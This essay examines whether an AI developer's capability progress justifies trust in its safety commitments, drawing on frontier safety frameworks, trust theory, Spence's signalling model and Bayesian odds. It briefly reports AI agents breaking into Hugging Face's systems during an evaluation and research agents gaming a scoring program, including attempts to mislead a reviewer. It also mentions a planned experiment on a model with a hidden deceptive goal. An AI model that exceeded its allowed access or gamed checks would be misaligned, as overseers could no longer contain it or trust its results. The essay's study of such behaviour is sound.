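# Can an AI developer's capability progress justify trust in its safety commitments?

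## What does it mean to trust a developer's safety commitments?

A safety commitment is a public statement by a company or a state about how it will keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, make such commitments. They promise to test new models for dangerous abilities, publish the results, protect the models from theft and, in some cases, stop work on a model they cannot make safe. Most commitments are voluntary, and the people who would bear the harm can rarely check whether they are kept.

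What outsiders can see is capability progress, a measured rise in what a developer's AI systems can do. It is tempting to let that settle the matter, by an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. This developer's AI systems have improved quickly.
2. A developer whose systems improve quickly is a well-run organisation.
3. A well-run organisation keeps its safety promises.
4. So this developer will keep its safety promises.

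Tests can establish line 1. The conclusion depends mainly on lines 2 and 3, and "well run" may not mean the same thing in both. In line 2 it means good at hiring, engineering, raising money and finishing projects, while in line 3 it has to mean something closer to doing what it said it would do, even when that puts it at a disadvantage. If the meaning shifts between the two lines, the conclusion does not follow, however fast the progress. People make the same argument about governments, using national technical achievement instead of model performance.

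### What developers promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains both a testing commitment and a disclosure commitment. OpenAI commits to running every covered model through a suite of automated tests before release and sending the results to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. It also commits to publishing, with each major release, the scope of the testing, the results and its reasons for going ahead, though it may redact or summarise them to protect intellectual property or safety.

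Security commitments mostly concern model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' policies. In its extracts, Microsoft promises to encrypt the weights of models that it rates high-risk and to limit who can access them. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, commits to pausing further development of a model's capabilities if the company cannot reach the level of security that the model calls for.

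In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the White House to test their models internally and externally before release, protect unreleased weights and publicly report what the models can and cannot do. Breaking the commitments carried no legal penalty of its own. Outside researchers later scored the companies' compliance.

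Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have signed since, according to METR. The signatories agreed to publish a policy stating the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

### From capability threshold to safeguard

The Seoul signatories each promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a set of rules for how the developer will test its strongest models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. Frameworks differ a good deal, but most use if-then rules. If a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability (a capability threshold), the developer must have certain safeguards in place before continuing.

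In its rules on biological weapons, for example, OpenAI first describes a route from the model to the harm, such as a person with basic technical training using the model to make a known pathogen. It then sets thresholds along that route. A model reaches "High" if it gives such a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if, once connected to the right equipment, it could make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

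To measure a model's capabilities, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, since refusals would hide what the model can do. It treats the result as a lower bound on what users may later get the model to do. OpenAI sets pass marks for the automated tests in advance, and can supplement them with slower checks, such as laboratory studies. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. A model at the High threshold needs stronger security, as well as safeguards against misuse before outside release. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the Critical standard.

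Other companies' levels differ in name and number. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its levels "Critical Capability Levels" and applies some mitigations before a model reaches them.

Under OpenAI's framework, the company judges itself at nearly every step. Its staff run the tests, its committee makes a recommendation, and its leadership can accept or reject that recommendation, overseen by a board committee. OpenAI will bring in outside testers only when it thinks a release warrants them and good ones are available. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Outsiders therefore don't have to rely on goodwill alone, although the developer still writes the framework.

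In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also reported new monitoring that used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Three months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) named GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These are the company's own accounts, but they do show that keeping its promises delayed its work and took computing power.

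### Trust and mere reliance

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024), a study written largely at Google DeepMind and Google Research, discusses the philosophical distinction between trust and mere reliance. To rely on someone is to predict their behaviour from their past performance, without considering their motives. To trust someone is also to expect that they will do what they ought to do, because they mean well or have given their word.

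Customers rely on a leading developer to release a stronger model every few months because it has done so for years. If no model comes, their forecast was wrong. If the developer promised to hold back a dangerous model and then released it, the public would have a complaint against the company as well as a failed prediction. Line 1 of the argument is a very good reason to rely on a developer for more progress, but line 4 is about trusting it.

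Gabriel and colleagues note that the more evidence people have for their expectations of another party, the less they need to trust it. An outsider who could inspect a developer's tests, security and decisions would need very little trust in its safety commitments.

It is unclear whether a company can have motives. Gabriel and colleagues respond that responsibility inside a developer is spread over so many people that trust properly applies to the institution rather than to any one employee. A claim about a company's intentions is then best read as a prediction of what its leaders, decision rules and incentives will lead it to do when keeping a promise would hurt the company.

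### Ability, benevolence and integrity

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), by the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, gives the standard account of what makes a party trustworthy. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor that party. The expectation rests on the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity.

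Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define ability as skill within a particular domain, so a person may be excellent at technical work and poor at a related task. For an AI developer, the relevant skills include finding dangerous capabilities in a model, protecting its weights from theft and shutting down a training run in time. Training a strong model is a different skill, though it surely overlaps with these.

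Benevolence is a wish to do good to the trusting party, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable, and one sign of it is that the developer does what it says. A benevolent developer can still have a reason to withdraw a promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's frontier safety framework, gives one such reason, which is that the world might end up less safe if a single developer paused while rivals with weaker protections carried on. A developer that accepts this reasoning can care a great deal about the public and still decline to be bound by a pause commitment, so its benevolence is not enough reason to count on the pause.

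Gabriel and colleagues use a simpler division. Competence trust is confidence that an AI assistant has the skills to do what people expect of it. Alignment trust is confidence that the assistant, or its developer, has the right motives and commitments towards its users. They were writing about users of AI assistants, but the division also applies to promises made to the public. Competence trust is then confidence that a developer can do what it has promised, and corresponds to ability. Alignment trust becomes trust in intentions, confidence that the developer will choose to do it, even when that puts it at a disadvantage. It covers both benevolence and integrity.

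Trust in a developer's intentions is much harder to justify than trust in its competence. Gabriel and colleagues point out that developers know far more than users about how their systems work and what safety checks they have made, and that commercial aims can compete with users' interests. A developer's promise is weak evidence of its intentions, because it can publish the same promise whether or not it means to keep it. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a statement of ethical commitment signals ethical intent only if the actors who make such statements do in fact behave better.

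### How a promise can fail

The simplest way for a safety commitment to fail is that the developer is unable to keep it. For example, a developer may sincerely want to detect a dangerous ability but have no test that reveals it. Anthropic says it expects to be able to show that its models will not carry out catastrophic sabotage, but it gives no guarantee, because the models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote the next month that its monitoring had not covered all the runs in which models used tools. OpenAI could clearly build strong models, but it had fallen short in containing them, and stronger models are harder to contain.

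A developer may also be able to keep its word and choose not to. Gabriel and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal among the cases in which companies betrayed their customers' trust. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official test and cut emissions only while it lasted, which took skilled engineering. An AI developer would do the equivalent if it found that a model had crossed a threshold, knew which safeguards the model needed, and released it without them because a rival was about to launch.

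A developer may also change a commitment before the time comes to keep it. All twelve policies in METR's comparison allow for their own revision, while only eight set conditions for halting development. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original included a commitment to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current version describes some of its safety goals as "not hard commitments". The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose writer pushed for the change, fairly points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but concedes that readers could easily have thought the company had bound itself.

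A developer can revise its safety commitments in good faith. The science of testing is young, and a developer that never corrected a badly drawn threshold would protect people less well. But the text of a revision may not show whether it is an honest correction or a convenient escape, especially when the change comes just as the old rule was about to constrain the developer. OpenAI has tried to limit its own discretion to make such changes. If a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

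Finally, a developer may have worded the promise so loosely that no conduct would count as a breach. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its own leadership decides what is sufficient. Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which leaves open how much profit the company would give up. A claim should be precise enough that someone could show it to be false, a useful test that Gabriel and colleagues take from Miles Brundage and colleagues (2020).

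xAI does well by that test. It will deploy a system only if the system answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. But a precise standard can still be lenient. According to the extracts in METR's comparison, xAI requires a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie, so a model that lied in 49 per cent of cases would pass. A developer can also be vague without being evasive. Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests or safeguards future models will need, and that seems right.

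Capability progress is most relevant to whether a developer is able to keep its safety commitments. A developer that trains leading models probably has the staff, money and technical understanding needed for good testing and security, so its progress is some reason to trust its competence, though a weaker one because those tasks are also getting harder. Readers can judge whether a commitment is vague from its text, without knowing how good the models are. Whether a developer will deliberately break a commitment, or rewrite it to avoid the burden, depends on its intentions. Capability progress is evidence about those intentions only if some further claim links technical success to the will to keep a burdensome promise.

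## Why might capability or commercial success be taken as a sign of responsibility?

People who connect technical success with responsibility usually have Anthropic in mind. It sells some of the most capable AI models and has a reputation as the most cautious of the large developers. Its leaders argue that the company can do more for safety if its models are among the strongest, and that customers reward it for its safety work.

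Those two arguments have proponents. A third, that the engineering skill behind strong models also produces strong safeguards, has no well-known advocate and is a reconstruction, though parts of it appear in Anthropic's writing and a recent experiment supports it. The last step in all three arguments, from success to trust in a developer's promises, is also mostly a reconstruction. Anthropic's leaders tend to claim that success helps them make AI safe and leave their audience to conclude that the company will keep its word.

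### Safety research needs strong models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the need for safety research on frontier systems as a major reason for the company's existence. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level, so researchers can't study them properly in weaker ones.
2. Some safety methods work only on large models, and any method may behave differently as models grow.
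3. Using someone else's model over the internet is not enough, because researchers need to look inside a model and retrain it.
4. So an organisation that wants to do the most useful safety research has to build frontier models itself.

Anthropic gives Constitutional AI, in which the developer trains a model on a written set of principles, as one example of a method that needs a large model. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (2023) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was planning a version of the company's model, Claude, with a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to test whether standard training would remove the deception. Researchers who can only send questions to a model can't run this experiment, because it requires retraining the model.

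Anthropic admitted that this position involves a difficult trade-off. Research meant to improve safety might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier.

The third premise is weaker than it looks, because some developers publish their models' weights and outsiders can retrain those models as they like. The argument then depends on how far the published models lag behind the best private ones, and on whether the most serious dangers appear only in the more capable private models. They might, so the argument still has some force.

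If all the premises are true, a developer that cares about safety has a good reason to want the strongest model, but a developer that cares only about revenue has one too. The two look much the same from outside while they are both training bigger models. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on *Core views*, Matuschak complains that the company did not discuss anyone's incentives, although its founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate. He argues that if Anthropic claims it will resist this pressure, it needs to explain why.

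The argument that safety research requires access to frontier models is also part of Anthropic's case against pausing alone. Careful developers who stopped "would lose their ability to do safety research", according to its February 2026 policy, quoted in Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* (2026). If a developer sincerely believes this, its commitment to pause is therefore less reliable.

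### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also thinks a leading developer can change how its rivals behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic aims to show that a developer can build carefully and succeed commercially, so that safety becomes "something on which AI companies compete". He calls this a race to the top.

If Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and does well, its rivals are supposed to copy the practice so that they don't lose staff, customers or good press. Amodei gives recruitment as an example. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few candidates have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), likes the idea but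 worries that candidates might name a practice just to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would give the rival a false impression of what matters to recruits.

Commercial success matters because rivals have little reason to copy a failing company. In October 2026 Amodei wrote that the forces behind the race are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". WIRED had published an article on the idea that June, headlined *Anthropic Thinks Its Own Success Is Key to Making AI Safe*. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre whose Helen Toner commented for it, describes the article as being about Anthropic's philosophy of advancing cutting-edge AI while positioning itself as a leader in safety.

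The main evidence that the race works is the spread of frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, hoping that competitors would follow, and TIME's *Inside Anthropic* (2024) noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had since released similar ones. But Dubach, in *Two Anthropics* (2026), points out that shared regulatory pressure could also explain the similarity. The White House commitments came two months before Anthropic's first policy, and the Seoul commitments and California's law have since added pressure. Anthropic may well have influenced what the other companies wrote, but they had reasons to publish frameworks even without its example.

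A better test would be a practice that Anthropic adopted without any government asking for it, and that rivals then copied. Amodei's recruitment story is roughly this kind of evidence, but he is its only source, and he refers to the practices only as "X".

The race to the top gives Anthropic a reason to keep some of its promises, since a company that visibly broke them would set a poor example. The reason is weaker for promises that outsiders can't check. It could even become a reason to break a promise that threatened the company's lead, if rivals pay attention because of that lead. So it matters how much of a lead Anthropic needs. Mowshowitz argues that a developer can race to the top from second place, or from a shared first place, and that Anthropic's pursuit of the frontier also encourages everyone else to go faster. If he is right, Anthropic could slow down a good deal and keep most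 of its influence. Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies on behalf of AI safety, has criticised the company for a comment that suggested the opposite, that "you can't do safety from second place".

Amodei's October remarks, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), were a reply to Calvin, who had asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. Amodei defended Anthropic's record by listing things it had done for safety at a commercial cost. For instance, it had supported California's safety law when regulation was unpopular, and it had refused to sell to companies under Chinese control. It had also had Mythos-class models since February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners, for defence against cyberattacks, until stronger safeguards were ready in June. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months by doing this.

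Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive, though he suspects that other considerations forced several of them. If Amodei's account of Mythos is right, the delay in releasing it is some evidence of good intentions. A developer far behind the frontier would have had no lead to give up, so being ahead creates opportunities to show restraint. But outsiders learned something about Anthropic from the delay rather than the lead, because another developer with the same lead could have released the model in February.

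### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind the frontier?

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude and decided not to release it. According to TIME, Amodei wanted to avoid starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and many people concerned about AI safety took the decision as a sign that the company put safety before money.

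The next year, Anthropic said in *Core views* that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It added that it had begun to deploy Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public systems was smaller. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable model available to the public.

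Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, alleges that its leaders repeatedly gave early investors, staff and others the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities and would release only "second-best" models. He objects that Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later models, which it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging that its policy had changed.

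Anthropic's defenders dispute the critics' account. An employee who joined in 2021 responded to a critical essay by writing that many of its factual claims were wrong. The employee still thought the company was an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well, and would quit if it crossed certain lines they had written down. Amodei does not directly address Samin's charge in his reply to Calvin, but he presents the race to the top as a strategy Anthropic has held for many years, which suggests he sees no change of policy to acknowledge.

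The published text partly supports both sides. "We do not wish to" expresses a preference rather than a promise, and the text also warns against letting careful researchers fall far behind. But staying close to the frontier is different from advancing it, and a reader in 2023 who knew that Anthropic had held Claude back could reasonably have expected the company to stay slightly behind its rivals. It is much harder for outsiders to establish what its leaders told investors in private. On the public record, Anthropic does not seem to have broken a written commitment, though it probably benefited from an impression that it later failed to live up to.

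If Samin is right about what the leaders told people, Claude 3's performance itself broke their promise. Anyone who took its test scores as a sign of responsibility would have been counting that broken promise in the company's favour.

### What customers pay for

According to the market reward argument, a developer with many customers has probably done its safety work well. Businesses such as banks and hospitals want an AI model that follows instructions, keeps information confidential and does not make things up. Much of the work that produces such a model is safety work, so a developer that does it well should win customers.

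Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, both hold versions of this view. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he told Kahn (2025) in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes a WIRED interview in which she said that no customer asks for a less safe product. Dario Amodei also argues that selling to businesses gives a developer better incentives than selling to consumers, because consumer companies tend to end up depending on advertising, which rewards them for making their products addictive.

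There is some evidence that security helps an AI developer win business. A Salesforce manager told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed his company to work more closely with Anthropic because they considered its model more secure. The manager was not neutral, since Salesforce is an investor in Anthropic, as TIME disclosed, but Kahn adds that independent safety tests supported the customers' view. The same methods can also both protect customers and prevent wider harm. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI models that screen what users ask and what Claude answers, to catch people trying to get around its rules. These can stop people from extracting a company's secrets or getting instructions for a weapon.

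Revenue is still a poor measure of safety work, because customers buy for other reasons too. Kahn attributes Claude's success with businesses largely to its performance on tasks they care about, above all writing code. The design company Figma chose Claude for a new product because its code was impressive, and Microsoft switched to it for some work because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. In late 2025 Anthropic was heading for annualised revenue of nearly $10 billion, more than ten times what it had made in 2024, but that figure doesn't show how much of the growth came from safety.

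Customers also notice some failures much more readily than others. A bank will quickly find out if its AI model invents figures, but it may never find out that the same model helped a stranger make a pathogen. Most of the people harmed by the pathogen would not be the developer's customers. A developer could therefore have excellent commercial reasons to stop its model from inventing figures and almost none to stop it from helping people make pathogens.

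Anthropic's experience with safeguards against biological weapons supports this. Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that its classifiers for this danger account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models and "thus cut into our margins". In his reply to Calvin, he added that they also block legitimate work, that biologists joke about how restrictive they are, and that competitors sometimes advertise their own models as more permissive. This safety work was therefore putting Anthropic at a commercial disadvantage. In February 2026, Amodei told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel more generally that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made things harder (Fortune, 2026).

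The public sometimes rewards a company for taking a stand. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Within days Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). But this dispute was highly public, and the surge was only days old when Axios described it. A developer that quietly skipped a test or loosened a capability threshold would not make such headlines, so customers could not punish it or reward a rival that had kept to its rules. In the same article Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a longstanding critic of unregulated AI development, said that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives".

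Where the market reward argument holds, it gives people reason to expect a developer to keep working on hallucinations and leaks for as long as that helps sales. A safety commitment matters most to the public when the work it requires is unprofitable, and the argument gives little reason to expect a developer to do that work. A company with many customers and investors might also keep its word because it has more to lose from a scandal, but that is a separate argument based on the company's dependence on others.

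### Do capable models make better safeguards?

According to the shared skill argument, building a strong AI model and making it safe require much of the same engineering skill, so a developer that improves at one will tend to improve at the other. Anthropic came close to making this argument in *Core views*. It pointed out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, made models more useful to customers and also became the basis for Anthropic's later safety techniques. It also observed that its capabilities work produces the models that its safety researchers study and use.

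The best recent evidence is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which tested whether AI agents could find ways to train alignment failures out of other models. An alignment failure is behaviour that a model's developers or users don't want, such as deceiving people or obeying a disguised harmful request. Two of the paper's three authors were affiliated with Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

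Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that public tests can measure. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small model with public weights. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. It could then read the other agents' results and try again. The rules barred the agents from training on test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.

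For each test the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that rose from 0.6 to 0.8 would therefore have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests of the same failure. A method scored zero if it brought no improvement on at least one test, so an agent had to improve the model's results on every test to succeed. The scoring program also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

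For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods selected for wider checks worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced bad behaviour in nearly all the simulated conversations that another AI system had set up to provoke it.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues gave 28 human safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience in the field, up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding chips, while a researcher cost $150 an hour. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

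According to the paper, this is not a direct comparison, since the humans had one attempt and could not revise it. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, so luck will have raised it somewhat.

In a smaller trial, an agent running on a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and with only 2,400 training examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65 per cent. Anthropic's released version, which had full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

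The study is good evidence that today's AI systems can help developers build safeguards. It is weaker evidence that each further gain in capability will help, because all the agents in the main experiments ran on the same model and the study did not compare stronger and weaker models as researchers. Chen and colleagues also limit their claims to failures that existing tests can measure. They did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. They suggest that work on harder failures, which may appear only over days of activity, could progress more slowly than capability.

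The researchers also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most often an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating. The researchers warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an AI researcher that pursued high scores more aggressively might be.

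Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research depends on judgements that are hard to check. AI systems doing this research could make systematic mistakes that neither they nor their human supervisors would notice, even if the systems were not trying to deceive anyone. The developer would then be confident that its next model was safe when it was not. If the systems' mistakes became more persuasive as they improved, capability progress could make this problem worse.

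Anthropic's staff don't claim to have solved alignment. In September 2026 Hubinger, who by then led a safety team at the company, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", or AI far beyond human ability. *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* (Davis, 2026) quotes this remark alongside a company report that lists solving those problems among its objectives.

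Cheaper safeguards could still improve a developer's conduct as well as its ability. Running five agents for 48 hours at $4 an hour each costs less than $1,000. A developer that can fix a failure for that price, plus the cost of the chips, needs very little goodwill to fix it. This is probably the best reason to expect a developer to keep more of its promises as its models improve, though it covers only the failures that someone knows how to measure. A more skilled developer may also trigger its pause commitment less often, but when it does, it will still have to decide whether to stop.

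## How much can a capability gain reveal about intentions?

A capability gain is evidence of good intentions only if developers that mean to keep their promises are more likely to achieve it than developers that don't. Even a large gain, such as doubling its models' test scores in a year, reveals nothing about a developer's intentions if developers that don't mean to keep their promises are just as likely to achieve it.

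Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50 per cent gives odds of 1 and a probability of 75 per cent gives odds of 3. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises confidence in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

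### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. Imagine 100 developers that have made the same promise, which all of them could keep, but only at a sacrifice. Fifty will keep it and fifty will not. Outsiders can't tell which are which, so their confidence that any one developer will keep the promise starts at 50 per cent.

Now suppose that keeping promises slows developers down, so that 70 per cent of the keepers make a large capability gain this year, against 90 per cent of the breakers. That makes 35 keepers and 45 breakers. Of the 80 developers with a gain, 35 are keepers, so confidence in a developer that made one should fall to about 44 per cent. The same calculation works for other assumptions:

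| Evidence | Probability if the developer will keep its promise | Probability if it will not | Likelihood ratio | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain, equally likely either way | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |
| Capability gain, if keeping promises slows developers | 70% | 90% | 0.78 | 44% |
| Capability gain, if careful developers advance faster | 90% | 70% | 1.29 | 56% |
| Costly act, such as holding back a finished model | 60% | 10% | 6 | 86% |

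It is hard to know which of the three assumptions about capability gains is most accurate. The resources Anthropic spends on safeguards against biological weapons suggest that careful developers advance more slowly. If Amodei is right that good practices attract staff and customers, careful developers may advance faster. The two effects could also roughly cancel out. Even under the assumption that makes capability gains the strongest evidence of good intentions, confidence rises by only six points.

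A long run of capability gains is weaker evidence about a developer's intentions than the number of gains suggests. At the favourable ratio of 1.29, about seven independent gains would provide as much evidence as the single costly act. But a developer's gains are not independent, because they come from much the same staff, chips and investors. Once it has made one gain, another is likely whatever its intentions, so the second adds less evidence than the first.

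The example also works for starting points other than 50 per cent. A sceptic who began at 20 per cent would move to 60 per cent after the costly act, but stay at 20 per cent after a gain that both kinds of developer were equally likely to make.

### Why both kinds of developer build stronger models

In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Michael Spence (1973) worked out when an act can reveal something that an observer cannot see. In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart before hiring. Education doesn't change what a worker is worth, but each unit of it costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers half as much.

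Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studied would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the wage of 1 available without studying. A more productive worker who studied would be left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only the more productive workers study, so the employer can rely on education as a sign of productivity. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would have the same result.

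If education cost everyone half a unit, both groups would study and the employer would learn nothing from it. The same would happen if the requirement fell to 0.8 units, because even the less productive workers would be better off studying, with 1.2. Economists call an outcome separating when the types act differently and pooling when they act alike. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), which explains the work behind that year's economics prize, signalling can succeed only if the cost differs enough between senders.

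Training a stronger AI model is very expensive, but the costs and revenue are much the same whether or not a developer intends to keep its safety promises. The expense therefore separates developers by whether they can build a frontier model, not by whether they intend to keep those promises. Spence similarly noted that a worker's characteristic may be a signal for some jobs and not for others.

Holding back a finished model reveals more about a developer's intentions than a capability gain does. Any developer would lose revenue by doing this, but one that intends to keep its safety commitments gets more in return. It may care about the harm it avoids, and it can expect to keep the reputation it earns. A developer that plans to break its commitments later would probably lose that reputation, so it has less reason to give up the revenue.

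This difference shrinks when an act requires little sacrifice or is compulsory. For example, publishing a safety framework reveals very little about a large developer's intentions now that California's law requires it. An act can also require too much sacrifice to be a useful signal. Rosenstock notes that such signals work only if honest senders can still make the sacrifice, and that a signal that is hard to fake can work without a large one.

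Not performing the costly act is also evidence. In the example, 20 of the 50 keepers and 45 of the 50 breakers don't perform it, so confidence in a developer falls to about 31 per cent if it had the chance to act and didn't. But the reason for its inaction matters. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes another possible outcome in Spence's model, in which employers attach no meaning to education and nobody gets any. Similarly, if customers and regulators ignored safety delays, a well-meaning developer would have less reason to delay a model to protect its reputation, so its failure to do so would be weaker evidence.

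AI developers differ from Spence's job applicants in two ways. Spence's employers eventually learn how productive their workers are and correct their beliefs. The public may wait years before a developer has to make a sacrifice it promised, and may not be able to see whether it did, so a mistaken belief about what an act reveals can last a long time. But Spence's applicants look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, while the few large AI developers repeatedly make promises to the same audience, which gives them more reason to keep their word.

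### Ability times willingness

So far the example has assumed that every developer could keep its promise. In practice some could not, and here capability matters more. Competence trust and trust in intentions then combine in one formula:

chance promise is kept = chance developer is able × chance it is willing if able

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer has a 0.6 chance of being able to keep a promise and a 0.5 chance of being willing if it is able. The chance that it keeps the promise is 0.30. If better engineering raises the first probability to 0.9, the chance that it keeps the promise rises by half, to 0.45, even though its intentions haven't changed.

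Better engineering alone can't raise the chance that the developer keeps its promise above 0.5. The developer would also have to become more willing. It could instead become less willing, because a stronger model is usually worth more money and so costs more to hold back. If willingness dropped from 0.5 to below a third while ability rose to 0.9, the developer would be less likely to keep its promise than before.

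For most safety commitments, the ability in the formula is skill at safeguards. Outsiders can't measure this skill directly, but they can test how a developer's models behave. If models reliably became safer as they became more capable, a capability gain would also be good evidence of skill at safeguards.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

In 2024 there was some reason to think that more capable models were also safer, because they scored higher on many safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined how many of these benchmarks measured anything other than capability.

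The study calculated a single capability score for each model from its results on twelve benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. It used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of results along which the models differ most. For the 26 chat models in the main analysis, the score captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the results.

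Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer:

| What the safety benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
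|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI (QuALITY) | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Conversation that people would prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
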